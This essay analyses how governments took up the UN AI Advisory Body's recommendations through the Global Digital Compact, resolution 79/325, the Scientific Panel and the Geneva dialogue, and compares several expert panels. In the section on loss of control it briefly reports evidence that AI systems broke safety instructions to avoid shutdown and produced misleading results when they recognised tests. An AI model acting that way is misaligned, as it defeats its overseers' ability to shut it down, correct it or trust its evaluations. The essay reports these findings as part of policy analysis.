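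Tallinn's name on the final report is hard to interpret. He may have thought a scientific panel was a good start, or won concessions in private that nobody else would recognise. He may also have disagreed with much of the text and relied on the note that no member had to endorse every point.

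## What governments adopted

Governments adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024, too soon after the final report for the Compact to have drawn on the published text. Guterres had proposed the Compact in 2021, two years before he appointed the Advisory Body, according to Digital Watch's guide to the negotiations, *Global Digital Compact*.

The negotiators worked from their own drafts. The first revision, which Digital Watch reproduces, dates from May 2024, when the members last met in person. The members could therefore influence the text mainly through their interim report and briefings.

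Some of the Advisory Body's ideas appear in the Compact. The first draft, also on Digital Watch, includes a warning that both "misuse and missed use" of digital technologies harm everyone, and the Advisory Body also counted underuse of AI as a risk. But the Envoy's office worked on both documents, so its staff could have supplied the idea to each.

The global fund is a clearer case. In the Compact, governments asked the Secretary-General for ways to finance AI skills and equipment in poorer countries, and told him to take account of the Advisory Body's recommendations on a fund. The request appears on *Objective 5.9*, a UN page that tracks the Compact. The members' interim report had listed functions, not institutions, so the negotiators almost certainly learned about the fund from a briefing or an advance draft. At least one draft had leaked, since Kerry commented on it.

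### The Compact and the seven recommendations

The Compact is a political agreement, not a treaty. In it, governments decided to set up a scientific panel and start a dialogue on AI governance. They called on standards bodies to work together on AI, and asked a UN commission on science and technology to form a working group on data. They also asked Guterres to propose a permanent office that would build on the Envoy's office. Almost every recommendation in the final report therefore had some counterpart in the Compact, which governments had finished before most diplomats could have read the report.

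| Recommendation | Position in late 2026 | Main dates and documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | At work, with 40 members | Compact, September 2024; resolution 79/325, August 2025; appointments, February 2026 |
| Policy dialogue | Held once; annual instead of twice a year | Compact; resolution 79/325; Geneva session, July 2026 |
| Standards exchange | No new UN body; standards organisations share a database | Compact; database opened in July 2025 |
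| Capacity development network | Launched with 19 signatories | Secretary-General's report, July 2025; launch, July 2026 |
| Global fund | Proposed but not created | Compact; Secretary-General's report, July 2025 |
| Data framework | Under discussion in a working group | Compact; report due by the General Assembly's 2026–27 session |
| AI office | No separate office; a wider digital office does much of the work | Compact; office set up in January 2025 |

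### The resolution of August 2025

The Compact left the details of the panel and the dialogue for later. Governments held a first informal consultation on 17 January 2025, according to the United Nations' *Pacto Digital Global*, and negotiated until the summer. The UN General Assembly adopted the resulting resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), on 26 August without a vote.

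A General Assembly resolution can create UN bodies and instruct UN staff, but on a subject like this it can only make recommendations to governments. In resolution 79/325, the Assembly "establishes" the panel and the dialogue, "requests" help from the Secretary-General, and "encourages" states and companies to contribute money. The resolution does not require any government to change its laws or any company to give the panel information.

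Governments changed several of the members' proposals.

| Feature | Final report | Resolution 79/325 |
|---|---|---|
| Panel's size | 30 to 50 experts | 40 experts |
| Panel's regular output | Annual report and quarterly digests | One annual summary report |
| Panel's other output | Reports on new risks and gaps in governance | Thematic briefs, when the panel thinks them necessary |
| Frequency of the dialogue | Twice a year | Once a year, for up to two days |
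| Serious AI incidents | Voluntary sharing by states | Not mentioned |

The change from two meetings to one also affected the balance between risk and development. The members had suggested that one meeting a year could focus on opportunities and the other on risks. Under the resolution, the single annual meeting is meant to serve development by helping AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals and closing digital divides. The resolution lists seven subjects under that purpose. The first is "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and the others include human rights, skills and open-source software. Loss of control is not on the list, although a government could raise it under safety or human oversight.

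The panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so its experts can describe a danger but should not tell governments what to do about it. The Advisory Body's members had hoped the panel would commission research on whether the world needed an AI agency. The panel could still summarise such research, but recommending that an agency be created would be hard to reconcile with that rule.

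Governments also excluded military AI, and tightened the exclusion as they negotiated. In the second revision of the UN General Assembly's draft, the words "non-military domain" only described the commitments in the Compact. The third revision, from June 2025, limited the resolution itself to that domain. The fourth, dated 17 July, extended the limit to all activities of the panel and the dialogue, and this did not change. The advisory body's members had finished their work ten months earlier, so the limit came from governments.

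The staff must support both bodies "within existing resources". The Assembly may decide whether to continue the bodies when it reviews the Compact in its 82nd session, which begins in September 2027.

### The first dialogue in Geneva

Governments formally launched the dialogue in New York on 25 September 2025, IISD reported, but its first full session was in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 organisations also took part.

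In November, Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never joined any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). That can't be literally true, because the whole General Assembly had discussed AI in 2024. He may have meant that 111 of the 118 countries in the Advisory Body's count had come to Geneva. If so, the dialogue had closed most of the representation gap the members had measured, at least in attendance.

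The agenda had four themes: opportunities, the AI divide, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and oversight. Before the session, the organisers held six months of consultations and received more than 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

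The Advisory Body's consultations in 2024 were full of specialists in health, schools and farming, so it was hard to separate their priorities from those of governments. In 2026 the two groups' priorities differed, which is some of the best evidence on where the emphasis on development comes from. If governments had the same priorities in 2024 as in 2026, a report written to win their support would naturally have put development first, whoever wrote it. "Safety" in the submissions could mean anything from protecting children to preventing loss of control, so the ranking does not show that companies and campaigners were mainly worried about frontier risk.

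The dialogue's two co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September 2026. They found agreement on four points, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI could do a lot for development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine who benefits.
- Human rights matter throughout an AI system's life, especially the protection of children.
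- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

The members had made all four points in 2024. Agreement among 163 delegations gives the points more political weight, but none of them covers what a government should do if a developer loses control of its model.

Tanner and colleagues reported that several participants at a Brookings forum thought the Geneva session was the first real chance for governments in the global South to shape AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) concluded that the UN's approach could not counter American and Chinese dominance in AI, but could help other countries link existing initiatives and develop shared safety baselines.

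The second session, on 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, has a harder task because its co-chairs must consult governments to agree "common understandings" on the priorities for international AI governance. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) identified the main difficulty as the forum's inclusion of every country, which makes it legitimate but makes it harder to agree on anything beyond the lowest common denominator.

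The timetable is also relevant to the members' argument against proposing an agency. They had expected regular scientific assessments to begin within six to twelve months, but about 17 months passed between the Compact and the appointment of the panel, and more than 21 before the first dialogue. Neither body needed a treaty or a large budget. A verification agency would need both, so the members' estimate that one would take more than three years now looks optimistic.

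### A fund without money

In July 2025 Guterres responded to the Compact's request with the report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (United Nations, 2025). It sorts countries into five tiers, from those with almost no AI capacity to those that build the most advanced models. A fund would start with the lowest tier, where private investors expect little return. For example, the fund might help a country with no AI strategy set up a national centre, buy a modest amount of computing power and train people to adapt existing models.

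Guterres suggested an initial $1 billion to $3 billion to help a group of countries move up a tier in two to four years. Spread evenly, that is $250 million to $1.5 billion a year, a range that includes the members' estimate of $350 million to $1 billion. By February 2026 his target was $3 billion, UN News reported.

He also listed unusual ways to raise money. Rich countries could cancel debt in exchange for spending on AI, or pledge future payments that the fund could borrow against, as donors have done for vaccines. Large technology platforms could donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. At the higher rate, raising $1 billion would require $2 trillion of transactions.

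That last idea is the closest the UN came to charging companies for poorer countries' access, which the members had not proposed. But it would still be a donation. Governments set this limit too, by asking only for "voluntary" options in the Compact. Some of them may have listened to companies before doing so.

The UN's tracker marks the Compact's commitment on financing as "completed" because its only milestone was a report from the Secretary-General, but the fund was still a proposal in November 2026. Governments ranked capacity-building first in the consultations, but this did not commit them to paying for it, and those that most wanted the money were not the ones that would have to provide it.

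### The network of training centres

The capacity network got further because governments could join using centres they already had or planned to build. In his report on financing, Guterres invited governments to create such centres and link them in a UN-supported network. Saudi Arabia and Kenya then held an event at the General Assembly to promote the idea, according to Alriyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia, Kenya Call for Inclusive AI Capacity-Building at High-Level UNGA Event*.

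The network opened in Geneva on 5 July 2026, the day before the dialogue. Representatives of 19 countries and organisations signed its framework, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* (2026). A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai represents China in the network and helped develop it.

Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026) traces the network directly to the Advisory Body's recommendations. Al-Abdulkarim of Saudi Arabia and Thigo of Kenya both served on the Advisory Body and might have taken the idea home. But Saudi Arabia had also helped to pay for the Advisory Body, and either government could have taken up the proposal without prompting from its member.

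Without the fund, the network has to rely on what its participants provide. A university team that wants processor time can now look for a centre to ask, but the centre may not have the budget to provide it.

### Standards, data and the office

Governments left AI standards to the organisations that write them. In July 2025 the International Telecommunication Union and two other standards bodies opened a shared database of AI standards. The database does part of what the members wanted from a register, but it cannot resolve disagreements over what "fairness" or "transparency" should mean. Nobody at the UN evaluates the standards, so the database avoids the overreach that worried Kerry.

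Governments chose to discuss data governance before creating a framework for it. Their working group covers data governance in general, with an emphasis on development, so AI training data is only part of its subject. The group could still propose principles like those in recommendation 6, but its task would not require companies to disclose what they trained their models on.

The members had recommended a small office for AI alone, but governments created a larger one with a wider role. The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies replaced the Envoy's office in January 2025. It supports the Scientific Panel and the dialogue, but also works on the rest of the Compact and on digital public infrastructure, according to its *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026* page.

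Gill, who was a member of the Advisory Body and headed its secretariat, runs the new office. He also chairs the steering committee of the fund that paid for much of the Advisory Body's work. That fund later supported the process that led to resolution 79/325, according to the Digital Cooperation Fund (2026). The continuity of staff and money from the 2023 launch to the 2026 dialogue is a good reason not to credit the 39 members with everything that followed their report.

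### Autonomous weapons

The final report's box on security includes a call for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. Guterres had set the same deadline in July 2023, before he appointed the body's members, so the date is weak evidence of their own views.

Governments had still not agreed on a treaty by late November 2026, when Guterres repeated his support for a ban at the Barbados summit, allAfrica reported. They discuss these weapons at UN talks in Geneva, where they decide by consensus, so a single country can block a treaty. The United States and Russia have resisted binding rules.

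These talks are separate from the panel and the dialogue, which cannot cover military AI. Guterres raised the subject at the opening of the dialogue anyway, according to allAfrica's *From Ai to 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The separation is awkward for anyone concerned about frontier risk, because a model that can find weaknesses in a power company's software is useful to both the company and an army, but the panel may assess only civilian uses.

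### What the main powers wanted

The United States took part in Geneva at working level. Tanner and colleagues reported that Katie Strickland, a White House technology adviser, emphasised adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. A month earlier, President Trump had signed an order that lets developers voluntarily give the government early access to advanced models and rules out compulsory licensing. The United States was also building its own group of partners, and 34 countries had joined it in a pro-growth statement on AI.

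China was much more supportive of the UN. Its diplomat at the launch of the capacity network supported AI governance "within the UN framework", according to the Hunan Provincial Government's *China Attends Launch of Global AI Capacity Development Network* (2026). But China's leaders had also proposed an alternative, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and in July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it.

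In the EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, the EU called the dialogue a milestone, asked for a credible and independent scientific baseline, and warned against a race to the bottom. The EU's position is closer than the American one to what people worried about frontier risk would want, although a common baseline does not commit anyone to act on it.

Developing countries usually negotiate through the G77. The South Centre, a think tank run by developing countries, often advises the group but does not speak for it. In its paper *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre asked for financing and measurable progress, which fits the priority that governments gave to capacity-building.

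Poorer and smaller countries asked for more than access. At the Barbados summit in November 2026, Prime Minister Mia Mottley wanted governments to require a "kill switch" when buying an AI company's models, so that they could cut the models off in an emergency. She also agreed that a company should pay if its AI agent hacked a bank in her country. Both demands go beyond the seven recommendations. They fit the Pulse Check, in which experts outside the Western group were more worried than Western experts about AI systems acting on their own.

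### Who set the limits

Governments were most likely to adopt the cheapest proposals. They created the panel and the dialogue, which cost little and impose no obligations, and expanded an office that already existed. They also supported a network that can run on whatever its participants contribute. The fund, which needed new money, did not open. This pattern fits the explanation that Member States set the limits. So does resolution 79/325, in which they cut the number of meetings, left out incident sharing and excluded military AI.

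It fits less well with the explanation based on company members. Those members had no part in the Assembly's decisions, yet the results were at least as gentle on companies as the report had been. But companies had other ways to reach governments. In July 2026, for instance, Manyika joined a new International Telecommunication Union commission on AI that includes both technology executives and heads of state.

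The recommendations that governments later adopted are weak evidence of what the members themselves wanted. One member could have backed the Scientific Panel as a first step towards an agency and another as a substitute for one, and governments would have adopted the same panel either way. The members had also spent a year hearing what Member States would accept, so when a recommendation succeeded, they may have correctly predicted what governments wanted rather than influenced them.

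The fund's failure is no easier to interpret, because it stalled when nobody paid for it, and that doesn't show whether the members who proposed it were sincere. The two bodies that did succeed were already in the Compact three days after the final report was published.

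## Comparison with other expert panels

Comparing the Advisory Body with other panels gives a rough idea of what a different group of experts would have written in its place, which governments' actions after 2024 cannot show. If membership mattered a great deal, panels with other members should have balanced frontier risk and development differently.

Four other panels are similar enough to compare. The Scientific Panel is the Advisory Body's most direct successor. The AI for Good Global Commission is a project of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies. The High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation wrote the 2019 report that led to Guterres's roadmap, and Gill co-led its secretariat. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, comes from outside the UN.

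| | Scientific Panel | International AI Safety Report | AI for Good Global Commission | Panel on Digital Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Since February 2026 | Full editions in January 2025 and February 2026 | Since July 2026 | 2018–2019 |
| Size | 40 | About 100 contributors to each edition | 44 founding members | 20 |
| Who chose the members | Secretary-General proposed, General Assembly appointed | Chair's team chose writers; governments nominated advisers | Not stated in ITU's overview | Secretary-General |
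| Members from companies | 7 of 40 | Few; mostly academics and nonprofit researchers | 27 of 44 | A minority, including a co-chair from Alibaba |
| Task | Summarise research on opportunities, risks and impacts, without prescribing policy | Summarise research on the risks of general-purpose AI | Find practical ways to build trust and widen access | Recommend how to cooperate on digital technology |
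| Funders | Germany, Japan, Spain, Omidyar Network Fund | British government | Not stated in ITU's overview | Governments and foundations |
| Main output | Preliminary report, July 2026 | The two editions | Calls for action at its first meeting | *The Age of Digital Interdependence*, June 2019 |

### The members of the Scientific Panel

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the Scientific Panel, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Guterres recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them for three years. None of the Advisory Body's 39 members is on the panel, which covers much the same subject.

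The new panel resembles the Advisory Body in its number of members from business and its regional mix. Four members work at large American technology companies, according to the biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members*: Girmaw Abebe Tadesse at Microsoft, Joëlle Barral at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel at Meta and Silvio Savarese at Salesforce. Another three work for the Russian bank Sberbank and two smaller firms, Multiverse Computing and CoastGIS. In total, seven of the 40 members come from business, compared with seven of 39 on the Advisory Body. The regional mix is almost the same, with 15 members from the Western group, ten from Asia-Pacific, eight from Africa, four from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Eastern Europe.

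The two groups differ much more in their other members. About 30 of the panel's members work mainly at universities or research institutes, twice as many as on the Advisory Body. The Advisory Body had ten officials, including a serving minister, but the panel has no ministers. The panel's members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. Neither works for a technology company, whereas a Google executive co-chaired the Advisory Body.

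### The vote and the rules on interests

The General Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to two, with two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States, which had asked for the vote, called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Paraguay also voted against the appointments, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, a managing director at Sberbank, because of a possible conflict of interest.

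Other governments tried to influence the panel's work on the day they appointed it. China wanted it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", and Iran wanted it to listen to developing countries. The United Kingdom asked the members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements.

In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who once negotiated on AI at the UN for a group of 134 developing countries, compares the panel with its counterparts on climate and biodiversity. In those bodies, a meeting of all member governments decides the rules on conflicts of interest and the approval of reports. The AI panel's founding resolution left most of these matters to the panel's experts. Developing countries had wanted governments to have a similar, light link to the panel, but richer countries opposed any channel for government influence.

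Panel members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict, according to the United Nations. They also promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. But the panel's preliminary report does not include individual members' declarations of interests. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticized this omission in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, and complained that the report names four donors without giving amounts or conditions. They did not accuse the panel of capture. They wanted a standing committee on conflicts of interest, and pointed out that the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database.

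Before this criticism was published, the UN had stated that disclosure and service in a personal capacity help keep the panel's advice impartial, and that UN officials do not review or approve the findings. This is a reasonable answer to worries about influence from the UN, but not from companies. If a member owned shares in a company whose models the panel was assessing, UN staff might know, but readers of the report would not.

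### Loss of control in the preliminary report

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) discusses frontier risk much more openly than the Advisory Body did. Its executive summary states that reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The main text also has a separate entry for loss of control, which the Advisory Body's list of 21 vulnerabilities did not. The entry appears under AI agents, which are systems that can plan and act with little supervision.

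They supported the warning with laboratory evidence that AI systems had broken safety instructions to avoid a shutdown, and that some leading models could recognise when they were being tested and produce misleading results. When the report came out, Bengio was blunter, saying in a statement published by the news site Common Dreams that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities grew.

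The panel's members were more cautious about weapons. They wrote that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological agents, but listed the extent of that danger as a gap in the evidence. Governments had confined the panel to civilian AI, so even with Bengio as co-chair, its members left out chemical and biological risks where these concern the military.

### Development in the preliminary report

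The preliminary report gives more space to frontier risk, but its main findings still address development slightly more often. Of the eight findings, three are mostly about unequal access to AI or what countries need to benefit from it, and two are mostly about systems that people cannot reliably measure or control. The other three cover the concentration of AI in a few firms, the erosion of a shared reality, and human rights.

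Some of the United Nations preliminary report is close to what the Advisory Body had written. The panel's members described countries' lack of computing power, skills and data, and suggested that Guterres's proposed global fund "may help". They discussed language in more detail than the Advisory Body had. In tests involving Tigrinya, which millions of people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation had confused smallpox with syphilis, and antibiotics with insecticides.

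Language also connects development to safety. AI models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data than in English, so a filter that catches an English scam might miss one about mobile money in an East African language. A company or government that improved safeguards in these languages would address both concerns. The Advisory Body could have said more about such connections.

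Tucker and colleagues, however, wrote that the panel had emphasized frontier AI and catastrophic risk and had covered existing harms and inequality much more thinly. The eight findings don't support the claim about existing harms and inequality. Their objection that the panel had not explained how it chose and ranked its subjects was stronger.

Virginia Dignum, who served on the Advisory Body, is one of the article's five authors. Her objection is a rare public sign of how one of the 39 members weighs frontier risk against other harms. It suggests that a stronger passage on loss of control might have met some resistance in 2024 even without pressure from governments or companies. But she was writing two years later, with four co-authors, about a different report.

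### Traces of members and staff

Tucker and colleagues also noticed that the panel's priorities matched the research interests of some of its prominent members. The references offer some support for this, since panel members repeatedly cited the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose first author is Bengio. They cited it, for example, on the "evidence dilemma", in which governments may have to act before they have good evidence because waiting for it may mean acting too late.

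But members' research also supports the parts on inequality. Anna Korhonen, a panel member from Finland, co-wrote the paper that supplies much of the material on neglected languages. Another member, Bernhard Schölkopf, co-wrote the article that supplies an explanation of why language models are more easily made fluent than factual. These citations are better evidence that members contributed what they knew than that Bengio's interests displaced everyone else's.

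Gill also coordinates the secretariat, as he did for the Advisory Body. In the preliminary report's disclaimer, members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral" agreement, a slip that was evidently copied from the Advisory Body's final report. The preliminary report also repeats the claim that 118 countries are not engaged in major discussions of AI governance, this time citing the UN's trade agency, although 163 countries attended the dialogue in Geneva within days of the report's publication.

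If staff had controlled the report's balance as well as the disclaimer, frontier risk would probably have stayed in the footnotes. It did not, which suggests that staff lacked that much power over the panel or had changed their minds by 2026. The editors for the preliminary report answered to the panel on content and to the UN University only on administration, so members had a formal defence against staff who wanted to soften a passage.

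The evidence about AI had also changed. In the United Nations preliminary report, members described a model that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. On a test of whether AI agents can reproduce known software vulnerabilities, the best score rose from 22.6 to 83.1 per cent in a year. The Advisory Body could not have cited either result in September 2024. Its members had promised to concentrate on near-term risks for which there was evidence, so in 2026 the same 39 people might have written much more about loss of control.

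### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report had a narrower purpose from the start. The British government commissioned it after the Bletchley summit as a summary of research on the risks of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of work. It makes no policy recommendations. Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated advisers for the 2025 edition, but Bengio led the writing.

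That edition sorted risks into malicious use, malfunctions and risks to society as a whole. It put biological weapons under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions, whereas neither had a clear place in the Advisory Body's list of vulnerabilities. It also covered the global divide in AI research, but as one risk among several. It did not propose training centres or a fund, since such proposals were outside its remit.

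Six of the Advisory Body's members also contributed to the 2025 edition: Gill, Kitano, Krause, Nelson, Schaake and Zeng. They served as advisers or as nominees of governments and the UN, not as the main writers, so they bear little responsibility for the text. Still, within about four months they put their names to two reports that treat frontier risk very differently.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, again provided the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Contributors included researchers from Apollo Research and the Carnegie Endowment, which had both made proposals while the Advisory Body was working.

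By 2026 there were separate scientific and UN assessments, much as Carnegie had suggested, with Bengio chairing one group and co-chairing the other. One report is almost entirely about risk, while the other's main findings give slightly more space to development than to risk. The groups' mandates can explain this difference far better than Bengio's views can.

### The AI for Good Global Commission

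Of the four panels, the AI for Good Global Commission is by far the most dependent on companies. Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, co-chairs it with President Paul Kagame of Rwanda. ITEdgeNews' *President Kagame, Salesforce CEO Benioff and ITU Secretary-General launch AI for Good* lists 44 founding members, including the chief executives of Amazon and Nvidia, the president of Microsoft, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Manyika of Google. Twenty-seven of the 44 work for companies, and most of the others are heads of state, ministers or heads of international agencies. Nobody on the list works mainly at a university or represents a digital rights group.

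Benioff said the first meeting would focus on AI infrastructure, trust and safety, and uses of AI in health, education, food security and disaster response, according to Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission*. That is mostly a development agenda, which executives can support without much sacrifice because it would also bring their companies customers.

Frontier risk is much harder to find in ITU's *AI for Good Commission Strategic Overview*. Its listed topics include reliable data in many languages, workers' skills, and AI's effects on young people's judgement and learning. Loss of control is not listed, unless it comes under "unintended consequences". More surprisingly for a group with so many executives, the list includes how the concentration of compute and data affects AI's development.

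An emphasis on development therefore does not prove that members from poorer countries prevailed, since the commission had a clear majority from business and started with much the same priorities. But ITU would probably have chosen such an agenda for any membership, because it has worked on internet access for years and modelled the commission on an earlier one for broadband. It also published the overview before the commission had done any substantive work, so the text is poor evidence of what Anthropic's co-founder or anyone else on the commission argued for.

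After their first meeting, in July 2026, the commissioners called for urgent action on trust, equitable access and practical uses of AI, according to ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026). These aims are broad enough that nearly everyone on the Advisory Body could have supported them.

### The panel of 2018–2019

Guterres appointed the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation in July 2018. Its co-chairs were Melinda Gates, the philanthropist, and Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Another member, Vint Cerf, worked for Google. As with the Advisory Body, one of the panel's two co-chairs came from industry, but the panel covered digital technology in general.

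*The Age of Digital Interdependence* (2019) recommended that every adult should have affordable access to digital networks by 2030. It also said that people should be able to explain the decisions of autonomous systems and remain accountable for them, and that machines should not make life-and-death decisions. The Advisory Body later took up most of these concerns.

The panel probably gave frontier risk limited attention more because it was writing in 2019 than because of who its members were. The best language models at the time could barely produce a coherent page, and the panel would have had few experiments to cite if it had written at length about uncontrollable AI. It also had to cover online payments, internet access and cybersecurity.

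The panels' continued focus on development is harder to explain by when they wrote. In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) argued that since 2019 the UN had treated AI mainly as a matter of economic development, whichever body was writing. On this view, UN documents treat the spread of AI as inevitable and focus on how more countries can take part. McNeil included the Scientific Panel in this pattern but credited it with confronting companies' economic power more directly than earlier UN documents had.

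McNeil's argument fits the panels' treatment of development well. Gates and Ma, the Advisory Body, Bengio's colleagues and a commission with many chief executives all gave prominence to poorer countries' access. They had little in common except working for the UN or one of its agencies. The argument is less useful for frontier risk, which the Scientific Panel treated quite differently from the Advisory Body, although both worked for the UN and had Gill in the secretariat.

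### Separating mandates from members

Too much changed between 2024 and 2026 to attribute the Scientific Panel's stronger language on frontier risk to its members alone. The panel had more researchers, fewer officials and different chairs than the Advisory Body, but it also had a scientific task and two more years of evidence. The share of company members and the mix of regions are easier to rule out as causes, because both stayed nearly the same.

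The Advisory Body's final report is closest in time to the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report. They came out four months apart, so new evidence doesn't explain why they treated loss of control differently. They shared six contributors, but most of the writers were different. That may have mattered, though the difference in mandate is a simpler explanation. Bengio's writers had to cover loss of control to fulfil their task, while the Advisory Body could move it to a footnote and still answer the question Guterres had asked.

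Mandates also affect who becomes a member. Governments wanted a scientific assessment from the Scientific Panel, so the UN looked for scientists, and those scientists elected Bengio. ITU wanted investment and practical projects, so it invited people who control money and companies. A panel's mandate could therefore explain even a perfect match between its members and its conclusions.

With only four cases, one unusual panel can change the pattern. Without the commission, for example, a reader might conclude that development comes first only where academics and officials outnumber executives.

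The four panels offer no useful comparison on whether to propose an agency, the question on which the Advisory Body's members had the most freedom. The Scientific Panel may not prescribe policy, and the International AI Safety Report makes no recommendations. The 2018–2019 panel finished before the idea had much support. The commission could take up the question, but it would be putting it to the heads of Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, whose companies the agency might inspect.
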